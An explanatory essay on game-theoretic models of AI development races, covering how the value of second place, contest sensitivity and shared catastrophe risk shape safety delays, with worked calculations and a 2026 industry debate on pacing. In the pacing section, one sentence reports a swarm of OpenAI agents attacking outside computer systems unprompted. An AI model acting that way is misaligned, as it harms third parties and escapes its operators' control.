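# Second-place payoffs and the cost of arriving late in AI race models

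## What a race model assumes about the loser

Race models belong to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists first built them to study companies competing to invent a product. Since at least 2016, researchers have also applied them to companies and governments competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to find out whether competition leads developers to skimp on safety. The answer depends in part on what a developer receives if a rival builds it first.

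Suppose an AI laboratory could release a new system today, but its safety staff want six more months to look for and correct dangerous behaviour. A rival is about four months behind and will keep working. If the laboratory waits, it lowers the risk of a serious accident but probably arrives second. It could lose its whole business if the first release captures every customer. It would lose much less if customers buy from several suppliers or switch readily to a better product that comes later.

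### The parts of a race model

The players in a race model are usually two companies or two states, though some models have more. Each player has an arrival time, the date it finishes or releases the system that everyone is trying to build. The player with the earlier date has a lead, and the other has a lag of the same length. A safety delay is time added before arrival or release to lower the risk of catastrophe. For example, a six-month safety delay turns a four-month lead into a two-month lag.

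If no catastrophe occurs, a player receives the first-place payoff, F, if it arrives first and the second-place payoff, S, if a rival does. The payoff gap, F − S, is how much more a player receives for arriving first, and the payoff ratio is S/F. If the winner would earn $10 billion and the runner-up $4 billion, the gap is $6 billion and the ratio is 0.4. A ratio of 0 means that second place is worth nothing, and economists call such a race winner-take-all. At a ratio of 1, players have no reason to care who arrives first. S can also be negative if losing harms the loser, and it can exceed F if the later player profits from the earlier one's mistakes.

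Most AI race models add a possible catastrophe, such as an accident with a system that its developer can no longer control. Some modellers give it a single probability at the moment of release. Others use a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. Many modellers assume that a catastrophe ruins both the winner and the loser.

The last ingredient is an equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and a model can have more than one. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, give an example with two firms that each choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that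 would permanently end their profits. If the firms start level and both keep to the pace of safety research, the paper's formulas give each firm a discounted future profit of 0.40 times its initial profit rate. If both race, it falls to about 0.345. A firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival races on, then resumes racing once the rival has caught up. Racing is therefore the best reply to a rival that always races, and joint racing is an equilibrium. Joint restraint is also an equilibrium, and both firms would prefer it, but neither can bring it about alone.

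### What a delay costs

A developer that delays a new system by six months loses six months of revenue from it, and users go six months without whatever it could do for them. These losses would occur even if the developer had no rivals.

A delay also raises the chance that the rival arrives first, in which case the developer receives S instead of F. The expected loss is roughly the gap between F and S multiplied by the added chance of losing.

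A developer that was going to be second anyway can still do worse by arriving later. If it is twelve months behind the leader, customers who were undecided at six months may have signed contracts and trained their staff on the leader's product. The second-place payoff, S, then shrinks as the lag grows.

The winner-take-all assumption affects the last two costs in opposite directions. A developer that loses its position risks the whole first-place payoff, but arriving even later carries no further penalty, because second place is worth nothing whether the developer is six months behind or sixty. Both costs depend on what second place is worth, and they are the subject here. The cost of time itself would be the same with only one developer.

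### From patents to AI

The assumption that the loser gets nothing comes from patent law. Around 1980 several economists, including Glenn Loury, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, modelled research as a contest for a patent, which gives one inventor an exclusive right. In several of these early models, a firm's past research had no effect on its current chance of discovery, so no firm could build up a lead.

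*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) was among the models that introduced leads. Each of two firms spends c per unit of time on research. A firm's chance of making the discovery at a given moment, μ, grows with its accumulated experience, and the patent is worth V. As long as neither firm has succeeded, a firm's expected profit per unit of time is μV − c. The value of the whole race to a firm is the sum of this quantity over all future dates, with each date discounted and weighted by the probability that neither firm has yet made the discovery. The sum contains no term for what a firm earns after its rival succeeds, so in the vocabulary above, F is V and S is zero.

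In this model, a winner-take-all prize does not by itself produce a frantic race, because competition also depends on running costs and the follower's chance of catching up. Suppose that research would be profitable for one firm working alone but would lose money for two firms that both kept going until the discovery. Then any head start, however small, makes the later firm drop out at once. Both firms can foresee that the leader will reach the break-even point first, and that the follower would then have to quit if it had not already. Competition revives if the follower can leapfrog, that is, overtake the leader in expected progress, for instance by being the first to complete an early stage of the research.

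Fudenberg and colleagues observe that a patent does not generally prevent imitation, and they do not claim that real losers get nothing. In their account, the contest is a race because payoffs jump at the moment of discovery, which requires only that the winner's payoff, F, be well above the loser's payoff, S. Setting S to exactly zero simplifies the algebra.

Patents will not reserve advanced AI for its first inventor, so the assumption that the loser gets nothing needs a different justification in AI races. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) gives the usual one, which is that the first system to surpass human researchers would speed up its owner's further progress so much that the owner would dominate every rival. Tan models two governments, each deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), described as AI able to perform all human cognitive tasks. Tan sets the second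 mover's payoff at approximately zero and contrasts this with ordinary research and patent races, where the first mover gains only an advantage in market share. That is accurate for many actual patents, but formal models of patent races often gave the loser as little as Tan's model does.

Tan's argument depends heavily on the value of S. In standard investment theory, uncertainty makes waiting valuable because a firm that waits can avoid an expensive mistake. Tan cites a 2002 result by the economist Helen Weeds in which enough uncertainty leads both firms to hold back, even in a winner-takes-all patent race. In Tan's model, however, a failed deployment ruins both countries, so waiting gives no protection against the other side's mistakes. A government faces the same expected ruin whether it or its rival deploys first, so its choice depends only on the difference between winning and losing.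 When S is near zero, that difference is almost the entire prize. The result is what Tan calls the suicide region, a range of conditions in which both governments deploy early even though the risk makes the expected value of doing so negative. Smaller disasters along the way do not deter them, because the prize is unchanged.

The cancellation holds only if the second mover faces the same probability of ruin whatever it does. Tan states this condition openly, but it is a strong one, and a safety delay that lowers the risk violates it. Tan also notes that waiting would regain some value if whoever causes a catastrophe privately bore much more of the loss, or if S rose above zero.

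In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms sell products throughout the race. A firm's rate of profit is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. A rival's progress reduces this rate but never brings it to zero. The race has no finishing line, so a firm that is behind keeps earning and may catch up. In one of their illustrations, α is 2, β is 1, and the follower trails by 0.1, which is the progress a firm makes at full speed in a tenth of a unit of time. The follower then earns about 74 per cent of the leader's rate of profit. If it trailed by one full unit, it would earn about 5 per cent. Depending on the lag, the formula can therefore describe anything from a near-tie to a nearly winner-take-all race.

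In this model, if the hazard is high enough, permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interested firms can hold back without a government forcing them to. The second-place payoff alone does not explain the contrast with Tan, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down, stop and start again, while Tan's governments make a single decision to deploy. Still, a leader in this model can pause, let its rival catch up and keep earning, which a winner-take-all prize would largely rule out.

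### The 2026 debate on pacing

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of its rival OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces their statement, which refers to intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

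On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. The plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately and on its own. Limits on the pace of progress are part of the second step, which requires the other companies to take part. *AI's most powerful CEOs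 hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all voiced support within nine hours.

Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would buy this time without sacrificing commercial advantage. The claim depends on coordination. If every developer stops for the same six months, the order of arrival stays the same and they lose only time. A developer that stops alone also risks its position, which was the objection most people raised. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) said that a laboratory or country that slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if they had held back. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are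 Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought that Anthropic and OpenAI saw their situation this way, and that neither wanted to slow down without some assurance about the other.

Whether the race is a dilemma depends on the gap between the first- and second-place payoffs. If the gap is small, a laboratory that expects safety work to reduce its own exposure to disaster can gain by slowing down alone, and the dilemma disappears. The first commercial reactions are weak evidence of the gap's size. Martin noted that AI stocks fell in the days after the announcements, and Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reported unease among buyers. But the heads of the leading companies had spoken up together, so a fall in share prices may reflect losses from slower growth across the whole industry more than any one company's loss of position.

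Critics made conflicting arguments. In The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the economist Christian Catalini asks why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves, while Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, says the companies could just stop. Catalini's question implies that falling behind does serious harm. Sinofsky's remark makes most sense if a company can fall behind without serious harm. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made both arguments on the day of Amodei's essay. Berkowitz lists Sacks among those warning that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and also quotes him daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

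Amodei's answer on China was that the lead American companies hold limits how far they can slow down. On this view, they stay ahead if the delay is shorter than their lead, and the rival passes them if it is longer. That is correct if the lead is known and the rival is predictable. When nobody knows exactly how far behind the rival is, even a short delay raises the chance of losing.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, came closer to putting a value on second place. Anthropic's strategy is to set an example on safety that competitors feel pressure to follow. Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company but says it still works to some extent for one that is not leading. He adds that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in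 *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, picked up on the concession, since a company that can raise standards from second place has less reason to race for first. He was more guarded about Anthropic's sacrifices, writing that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not. If a company cares about influence, the influence it keeps as runner-up is part of S, whatever happens to its sales. But Amodei's essay also insists that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. For Amodei, then, second place keeps some of its value if the winner is another American company, but very little if it is the Chinese government.

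## The payoff gap as the price of a safety delay

A short calculation shows how much such differences in the value of second place matter. Suppose a laboratory with one rival is considering a safety delay and has probability p of arriving first. If we ignore catastrophe for now, its expected payoff is pF + (1 − p)S, where F is the payoff for first place and S the payoff for second. This equals S + p(F − S), so the laboratory gets S whoever wins, plus the gap F − S if it arrives first.

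A delay lowers p, the laboratory's chance of arriving first. If the delay changes neither the first-place payoff F nor the second-place payoff S, the laboratory's expected payoff falls by the drop in p multiplied by F − S. For example, if F is 100 and the delay lowers p by ten percentage points, the expected loss is 10 when S is 0, 4 when S is 60, and zero when S is 100.

Economists who study research races have long separated this cost of losing position from the cost of time. Doraszelski (2008) recounts that Beath and colleagues distinguished in 1989 between a firm's "profit incentive" and the "competitive threat" it faces. The profit incentive is how hard the firm would work against a rival that did nothing, and the competitive threat is how hard it would work against a rival whose effort had no limit. Only the competitive threat depends on what the firm would have left if it lost.

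### How much a month of lead changes the odds

To calculate the fall in p, a modeller has to assume how strongly the chance of winning depends on the lead. A common choice is the logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−κL)), where L is the laboratory's lead in months (negative when it is behind) and the constant κ is the contest sensitivity. Each extra month of lead multiplies the laboratory's odds of winning, p/(1 − p), by e^κ. If κ is zero, p is 1/2 whatever the lead, while a very large κ makes even the slightest lead decisive.

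The economist Li Gan uses a value of 0.075 per month in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). At that value, one month of lead multiplies the odds by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. Gan chose the number to make a larger model fit an assumed speed of development, so it is used here as an illustration.

Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares two families of curves. In the first, the odds depend on the ratio between what the two sides commit. In the second, which includes the logistic curve, they depend on the difference. When the second family is applied to arrival dates, a one-month lead is worth the same in a six-month race as in a six-year race. That is reasonable if customers sign up at a steady rate, but less so if AI speeds up its own development, because a month near the end of such a race could be worth far more than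 a month at the beginning.

On this curve, one more month of delay lowers p by about κp(1 − p), and so lowers the expected payoff by about κp(1 − p)(F − S). The loss is largest at a tie, where p(1 − p) is one quarter. With κ at 0.075, the first month of delay lowers a level laboratory's chance of winning by 1.9 percentage points. The drop is 1.5 points for a laboratory with a one-year lead and 0.9 for one with a two-year lead. The table shows how much expected payoff a laboratory that starts level with its rival loses from longer delays, when first place is worth 100.

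| Delay | Chance of arriving first | Cost if S = 0 | Cost if S = 30 | Cost if S = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 44% | 5.6 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 39% | 11.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| 12 months | 29% | 21.1 | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| 24 months | 14% | 35.8 | 25.1 | 14.3 |

The same formula applies to the laboratory that is four months ahead and wants six months for safety work. The delay would lower its chance of arriving first from 57 to 46 per cent. If the winner earns $10 billion and the runner-up $4 billion, the laboratory's expected payoff falls by about $670 million. If the runner-up earns nothing, it falls by about $1.1 billion. Both figures are far below the full prize because the delay lowers the chance of winning by only 11 percentage points.

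A low κ is hard to distinguish from a high S by watching how racers behave. At a tie, the first month of delay lowers a laboratory's expected payoff by (κ/4)(F − S), so doubling κ and halving the gap leaves the loss unchanged. A laboratory that hurries may believe that a small lead decides the race but first place is worth only modestly more than second, or that winning takes a larger lead but is worth far more. These beliefs imply clearly different losses only over long delays. With F at 100, a six-month delay lowers expected payoff by 11.1 if κ is 0.075 and S is zero, and by 10.5 if κ is 0.15 and S is 50. After 24 months the losses are 35.8 and 23.7. The loss is smaller in the second case because the laboratory has almost no chance of winning by then, and the gap between first and second place is only 50.

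### When a catastrophe would ruin both racers

So far, the delay has only lowered the racer's expected payoff. Now suppose that a catastrophe would leave both racers with nothing, and that safety work makes a catastrophe less likely. Let H be the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole race. The chance of escaping catastrophe is then e^(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 0.5 means a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe.

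The laboratory's expected payoff is now the chance of survival, e^(−H), multiplied by S + p(F − S). An extra month of safety work raises the first factor and lowers the second. If the month cuts cumulative hazard, H, by 0.01, the chance of survival rises by about 1 per cent of its previous value. The second factor falls by κp(1 − p)(F − S), and dividing this by S + p(F − S) gives the proportional fall. The month is worth taking if the proportional rise in the chance of survival is larger than this fall.

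At a tie, p is one half and the second percentage simplifies to (κ/2)(F − S)/(F + S). With κ at 0.075, a winner-take-all racer should delay for a month only if that cuts cumulative hazard by more than 3.75 per cent. If second place is worth half as much as first, the threshold falls to 1.25 per cent. If the two places are worth the same, any reduction justifies the delay.

The size of the first prize now matters only relative to the second. Suppose that F rises from $10 billion to $100 billion and S from $5 billion to $50 billion. The gap grows tenfold, so losing position costs ten times as much, but a catastrophe would also destroy ten times as much. The payoff ratio is still 0.5, and the break-even point stays at 1.25 per cent. If F alone had risen tenfold, the ratio would have dropped to 0.05 and the break-even point would have risen to 3.4 per cent. However large F becomes, the break-even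 point cannot exceed 3.75 per cent unless S is negative. A bigger AI market is therefore a reason to take more risk only if the winner's share also grows.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a related result in a different kind of model, in which two firms each develop a technology until they choose to stop for good, and development itself creates the hazard. If its rival is not advancing, a firm should stop once the proportional gain in profit from further progress no longer exceeds the hazard. Multiplying every profit by ten does not change the proportional gain, so the stopping date stays the same. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the first point at which two equally advanced firms would each meet this condition for stopping.

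Leaders and followers face different break-even points. In a winner-take-all race, the general formula reduces to κ(1 − p). A laboratory with a one-year lead then needs a hazard cut of 2.2 per cent to justify another month of delay, while one that is a year behind needs 5.3 per cent. Waiting would reduce each laboratory's chance of winning by the same amount, but the follower has a smaller expected payoff to protect. Raising the payoff ratio to 0.5 lowers these thresholds to 0.9 and 1.2 per cent, so a larger second-place payoff does more to make delay worthwhile for the follower than for the leader.

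The argument so far assumes that a racer who delays reduces the danger to itself. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes the opposite, but the second-place payoff still matters there. Suppose the follower keeps a share s of the value of AI and the leader takes the rest. If deployment costs I and the system is safe with probability q, a government deploys as soon as the value reaches I/((1 − 2s)q). With I at 10 and q at one half, that threshold is 20 when the follower gets nothing and 40 when the follower gets a quarter. At an equal split, no value is high enough to make rushing worthwhile. Sharing the value therefore slows the race in Tan's model too, but only by shrinking the gap between the leader's payoff and the follower's.

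In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the gap by modelling the choice between pausing and racing. Two states compete for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the superintelligence, while a state that pauses and still wins has none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C, so W is the payoff gap. As in the logistic model above, a lead raises a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee it.

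This example applies the formulas of Roussel and colleagues to two evenly matched states in the better-informed of their cases. If the rival pauses and the winner takes everything, a state should also pause once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If W is 0.7, so that the loser keeps 30 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.8. If the rival races, the thresholds are 8.9 when the winner takes everything and 5.9 when W is 0.7. Letting the loser keep 30 per cent lowers the threshold whether the rival pauses or races, but in this example the rival's behaviour matters more.

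### Safe leads, harmful losses and fading second places

The logistic curve with κ at 0.075 describes a race in which nobody is ever sure of winning, but some leads are safer than that. Suppose a laboratory knows it is exactly six months ahead and that whoever arrives first is certain to win. A delay of five months and 29 days leaves it in first place, while a delay slightly longer than six months reduces its payoff by the whole gap. Judging the delay one month at a time would mislead this laboratory, because the first five months have no effect on its position and give no sign that the sixth will.

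When the leader is unsure how large its lead is, its expected loss rises gradually with the length of the delay instead of all at once. If the rival is equally likely to be anywhere between four and eight months behind, the leader loses nothing by delaying three months, half the payoff gap on average by delaying six, and all of it by delaying eight. A low κ can represent this uncertainty as well as customers who don't all choose the first product.

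How long a leader can pause without losing its lead depends on how long a rival would need to catch up during the pause, which may be longer than the present gap between them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that America leads China by about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted, since much Chinese progress comes from learning from American models and using American algorithms. A six-month halt could easily forfeit the lead if China needed only four to eight months to catch up, but would use up about half of the available time if China needed a year. Both figures are the group's judgements, and a pause that relied on the longer one would need some margin for error.

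A loss can also leave a racer worse off than if nobody had built the system. If F is 100 and S is −50, the gap is 150, and a six-month delay from a tie lowers the racer's expected payoff by 16.6 before any safety benefit, 50 per cent more than in a winner-take-all race. With catastrophe still valued at zero, the break-even hazard cut rises to 11.25 per cent a month. This cut grows without limit as S approaches −100, because a tied racer's expected payoff from surviving approaches zero. If S is below −100, that payoff is negative, so the racer would prefer a catastrophe to an even chance of winning.

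For most real governments that conclusion would be absurd, and it comes from giving catastrophe a payoff of zero. A disaster that killed a country's people would be much worse for that country than losing a race. Measuring both payoffs from the catastrophe corrects this. If catastrophe is worth −200, first place is 300 better and second place is 150 better, so the ratio is 0.5 and the break-even point returns to 1.25 per cent. Hatred or fear of a rival therefore makes a racer reckless only to the extent that the racer regards defeat as nearly as bad as catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues never let S fall below zero, but they let the harm from catastrophe exceed the value of winning.

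The third difficulty is that the second-place payoff, S, can shrink with time. Suppose S is 60 for a laboratory that starts level and falls by 2 for every month the laboratory falls behind. After a six-month delay, S is 48 and the expected payoff has fallen by 11.8, from 80 to about 68, compared with a fall of 4.4 when S stayed at 60. The 11.8 loss is slightly larger than the loss from the same delay in a winner-take-all race, even though this laboratory has a much higher expected payoff both before and after the delay.

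Each month of delay, the decline in S reduces a laboratory's expected payoff by the monthly loss in S multiplied by its chance of coming second, so it most affects laboratories that are already behind. For one that trails by two years, the decline in S takes about 1.7 a month off the expected payoff, while the fall in its odds of winning takes off only about 0.8. Including the risk of catastrophe softens the comparison with winner-take-all. At a tie, the decline in S raises the break-even hazard cut from 0.94 to 2.2 per cent a month, still well below the winner-take-all figure of 3.75. To estimate how much a delay would reduce its expected payoff, a laboratory therefore needs to know how quickly S falls as well as its value at a single moment.

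### A prize for the winner and a stake for every survivor

Gan's paper combines these pieces in a model with several laboratories and a danger that depends on how fast they work. The race covers what the paper calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capabilities research, allocates 5 per cent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

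If laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, they finish in 18 months. A laboratory that cuts its share to 25 per cent finishes after about 22 months, a delay of only about four months, because its computing power doubles every six months in any case.

The hazard rises with the capability of the systems and the speed of progress, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. In a slower race, laboratories know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer exposed to whatever dangers that level brings. With half of computing power in research, an extra month cuts cumulative hazard by 10.8 per cent through added safety knowledge and raises it by 2.6 per cent through longer exposure. The net reduction, which Gan calls the value of a month, is about 8.3 per cent.

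A catastrophe at any laboratory leaves all of them with nothing. Otherwise, every laboratory keeps a stake, B, and one also wins a commercial prize, Π. The chance of winning follows the logistic rule, extended to several racers. Each laboratory has a weight of e^(−κT), where T is its arrival date, and its chance is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. When three laboratories are level, each has a one-third chance. If one is a year ahead of the other two and κ is 0.075 per month, its chance is 55 per cent.

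A laboratory will accept another month of delay if the hazard it removes outweighs what it gives up. With N laboratories, each is responsible for one Nth of the total hazard, so a month's delay by one laboratory removes only one Nth of what a month's delay by all of them would. The laboratory that delays takes a small loss from waiting for its payoff, at a discount rate of r per month, and lowers its chance of winning. At a tie, each laboratory's chance is 1/N, and a month's delay lowers it by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). Multiplying this reduction by the prize Π and dividing by the expected payoff Π/N + B gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize as a share of everything the industry stands to receive.

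Setting benefit equal to cost and multiplying both sides by N gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Laboratories keep speeding up until the value of a month reaches this hurdle. With three laboratories, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize.

In the terms used earlier, the winner receives F = Π + B and each loser receives S = B, so the payoff gap F − S is the prize Π. With two laboratories that each count the full hazard, Gan's contest term equals the (κ/2)(F − S)/(F + S) derived above. Gan's p is the chance of winning the prize. Finishing early raises that chance, but a laboratory that finishes later can still win, so F and S are the payoffs to winning and losing the market rather than to finishing first and second.

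Gan varies the prize's share of industry value while holding κ at 0.075. For three laboratories, shares of 75, 50 and 25 per cent correspond to payoff ratios of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. In the last row of the table, speed does not affect who wins the prize. A payoff ratio of 1 would give the same result, because there would be no prize.

| Payoff ratio | Racing hurdle, per month | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
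|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.0% | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 0.25 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| No speed contest | 0.75% | 0.3% | 55 months | 12% |

Raising the payoff ratio from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the chance of catastrophe by 26 percentage points. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.25 cuts it by only six, mainly because research is hard to slow much while computing power keeps doubling. Cutting the share of research from 95 to 50 per cent adds a delay of little more than three months.

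Much of the damage from the prize depends on how hazard is divided among the laboratories, so the last row does not show that the prize alone causes nearly all of the danger. Gan calculates that if the laboratories kept competing for the same prize but each counted in full the hazard that its own research adds, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 per cent. A single pace binding on all three laboratories would reduce it to 6 per cent.

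The hurdle rises with the number of competitors. With the prize at three times the stake, it is 5.0 per cent a month for two laboratories, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four, and the share of computing power used for research rises from 11 to 50 to 95 per cent. The payoff ratio is 0.25 in all three cases, so it cannot by itself determine how hard laboratories race. The result depends partly on Gan's assumption that extra laboratories divide a given hazard among themselves. If each brings its own hazard instead, they need not race harder as their number grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that the number of firms matters. Above a critical market size, firms in its model race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value.

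Gan's figures also show that a laboratory that slows down alone can end up slightly worse off, even though it makes itself and everyone else considerably safer. Suppose that one of the three laboratories adopts the very slow pace that would be best if all of them followed it. The other two ease off from 50 to 35 per cent research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. But the slow laboratory finishes about four years after its rivals, and by the contest formula its chance of the prize drops from one third to about 1 per cent. If F is 100 and S is 25, its expected payoff falls from 12.5 to about 11.2, even before discounting.

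### How far to trust the numbers

Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, then solved for the κ that would make this their best choice. The resulting value, 0.075, is therefore not based on data about customers or market shares. It depends heavily on how dangerous the race is assumed to be. In the main calculation, full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a risk that laboratories would run only if competition were strong. When Gan lowers the chance to 25 per cent, the value of a month falls from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent, and the hurdle formula then implies a κ of only about 0.01. With that κ, a six-month delay from a tie in a winner-take-all race would reduce a laboratory's expected payoff by about 1.5 out of 100 instead of 11.

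No value of κ makes laboratories choose the 50 per cent share if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same is true if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because discounting and the division of hazard would then push laboratories past that share even without a contest.

Even a correct observation of how fast laboratories work would reveal only the product κπ, because halving κ has the same effect on the race as halving the prize share. A payoff ratio of 0.1 with κ at 0.05 fits the assumed speed as well as a ratio of 0.5 with κ at 0.15. The table therefore predicts what would happen if the ratio changed and κ did not. It does not show which row describes the present industry, and a laboratory's haste is not evidence that second place is worth little.

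The starting figures are illustrative as well. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies from the AI Futures Project. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the numbers "for the sake of example". Gan's estimate of how much safety research helps also rests on the group's guess that strict regulation could cut the risk to about 40 per cent.

Two simplifications in Gan's model affect how much a laboratory loses by delaying. Each laboratory chooses one research share for the whole period, so it can't pause, watch what its rivals do and then speed up again. The stake B is also the same for every laboratory that loses, however late it finishes. The laboratory that arrived four years after its rivals therefore keeps all of its 25, although its customers might well have gone elsewhere by then.

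## How much a loser minds the rival's win

Gan's stake is the money a laboratory still makes after losing the market. A racer may also care who wins for reasons other than its own income. A government might value an ally's success almost as much as its own, but consider an enemy's success little better than an accident that ruins everyone. Several modellers therefore treat the second-place payoff, S, as the value the loser places on a rival's safe success.

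### A race won by skill and risk-taking

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team in the model has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A losing team's carelessness therefore does no direct harm.

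A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins if enmity is 0, and regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster if enmity is 1. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's win is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Since F is 1 and S is 1 − e, the payoff gap is e and the payoff ratio is 1 − e.

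Now suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, because that is the chance that its riskier project succeeds. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The second team is indifferent when

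s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. If it chose a level above Δ/e, the second team would gamble and overtake it. Some lower safety levels are also equilibria, but they depend on the second team threatening a gamble that it would regret winning.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2, the second team would have to run 20 percentage points more risk than the leader to draw level. When enmity is 1, the leader's safety is then 0.2, so disaster follows four times out of five. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.4. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can take every precaution.

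Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when chance determines each team's capability. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Enmity | Payoff ratio | Risk if everyone knows all capabilities | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if nobody knows any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 42% | 56% | 0% |
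| 0.2 | 0.8 | 19% | 44% | 0% |

In these cases ignorance is the safest condition, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When capabilities are public, teams sometimes discover that the race is close, and both cut corners. But they may also discover that one team is well ahead. When enmity is low, a modest lead is enough for the leader to take full precautions, so public knowledge becomes less dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability.

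The e in Δ/e comes from the second team's decision, so the leader's safety depends on how much the follower minds losing. This is easy to miss when every team has the same enmity. The leader's own enmity doesn't affect the result, because the leader would rather win at Δ/e than lose to a less careful team. A leader that wants time for safety work therefore has a selfish reason to make its victory less alarming to the team behind it.

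### When luck helps decide the winner

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. If the teams are tied (Δ = 0) and both know it, even an enmity of 0.01 drives safety to zero, because either team can win by taking slightly more risk than the other.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) remove this feature in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. Two states again trade safety for speed, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − η to the loser, where η is enmity. But the state with the better score is only more likely to win, with a probability given by a logistic curve. Their decisiveness constant m plays the same role as the contest sensitivity κ, but applies to leads in score instead of months.

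Under these payoffs, if two states know they are level, a small cut in one state's safety raises its chance of winning by m/4 times the size of the cut. Winning is worth ηs more than losing, where η is enmity and s is the safety level. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the half of cases where the state would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when (m/4)ηs = 1/2, so each state chooses a safety level of 2/(mη), or full safety if that is more than 1. With m at 10, the safety level is 0.2 when enmity is 1, 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, and 1 when enmity is 0.2.

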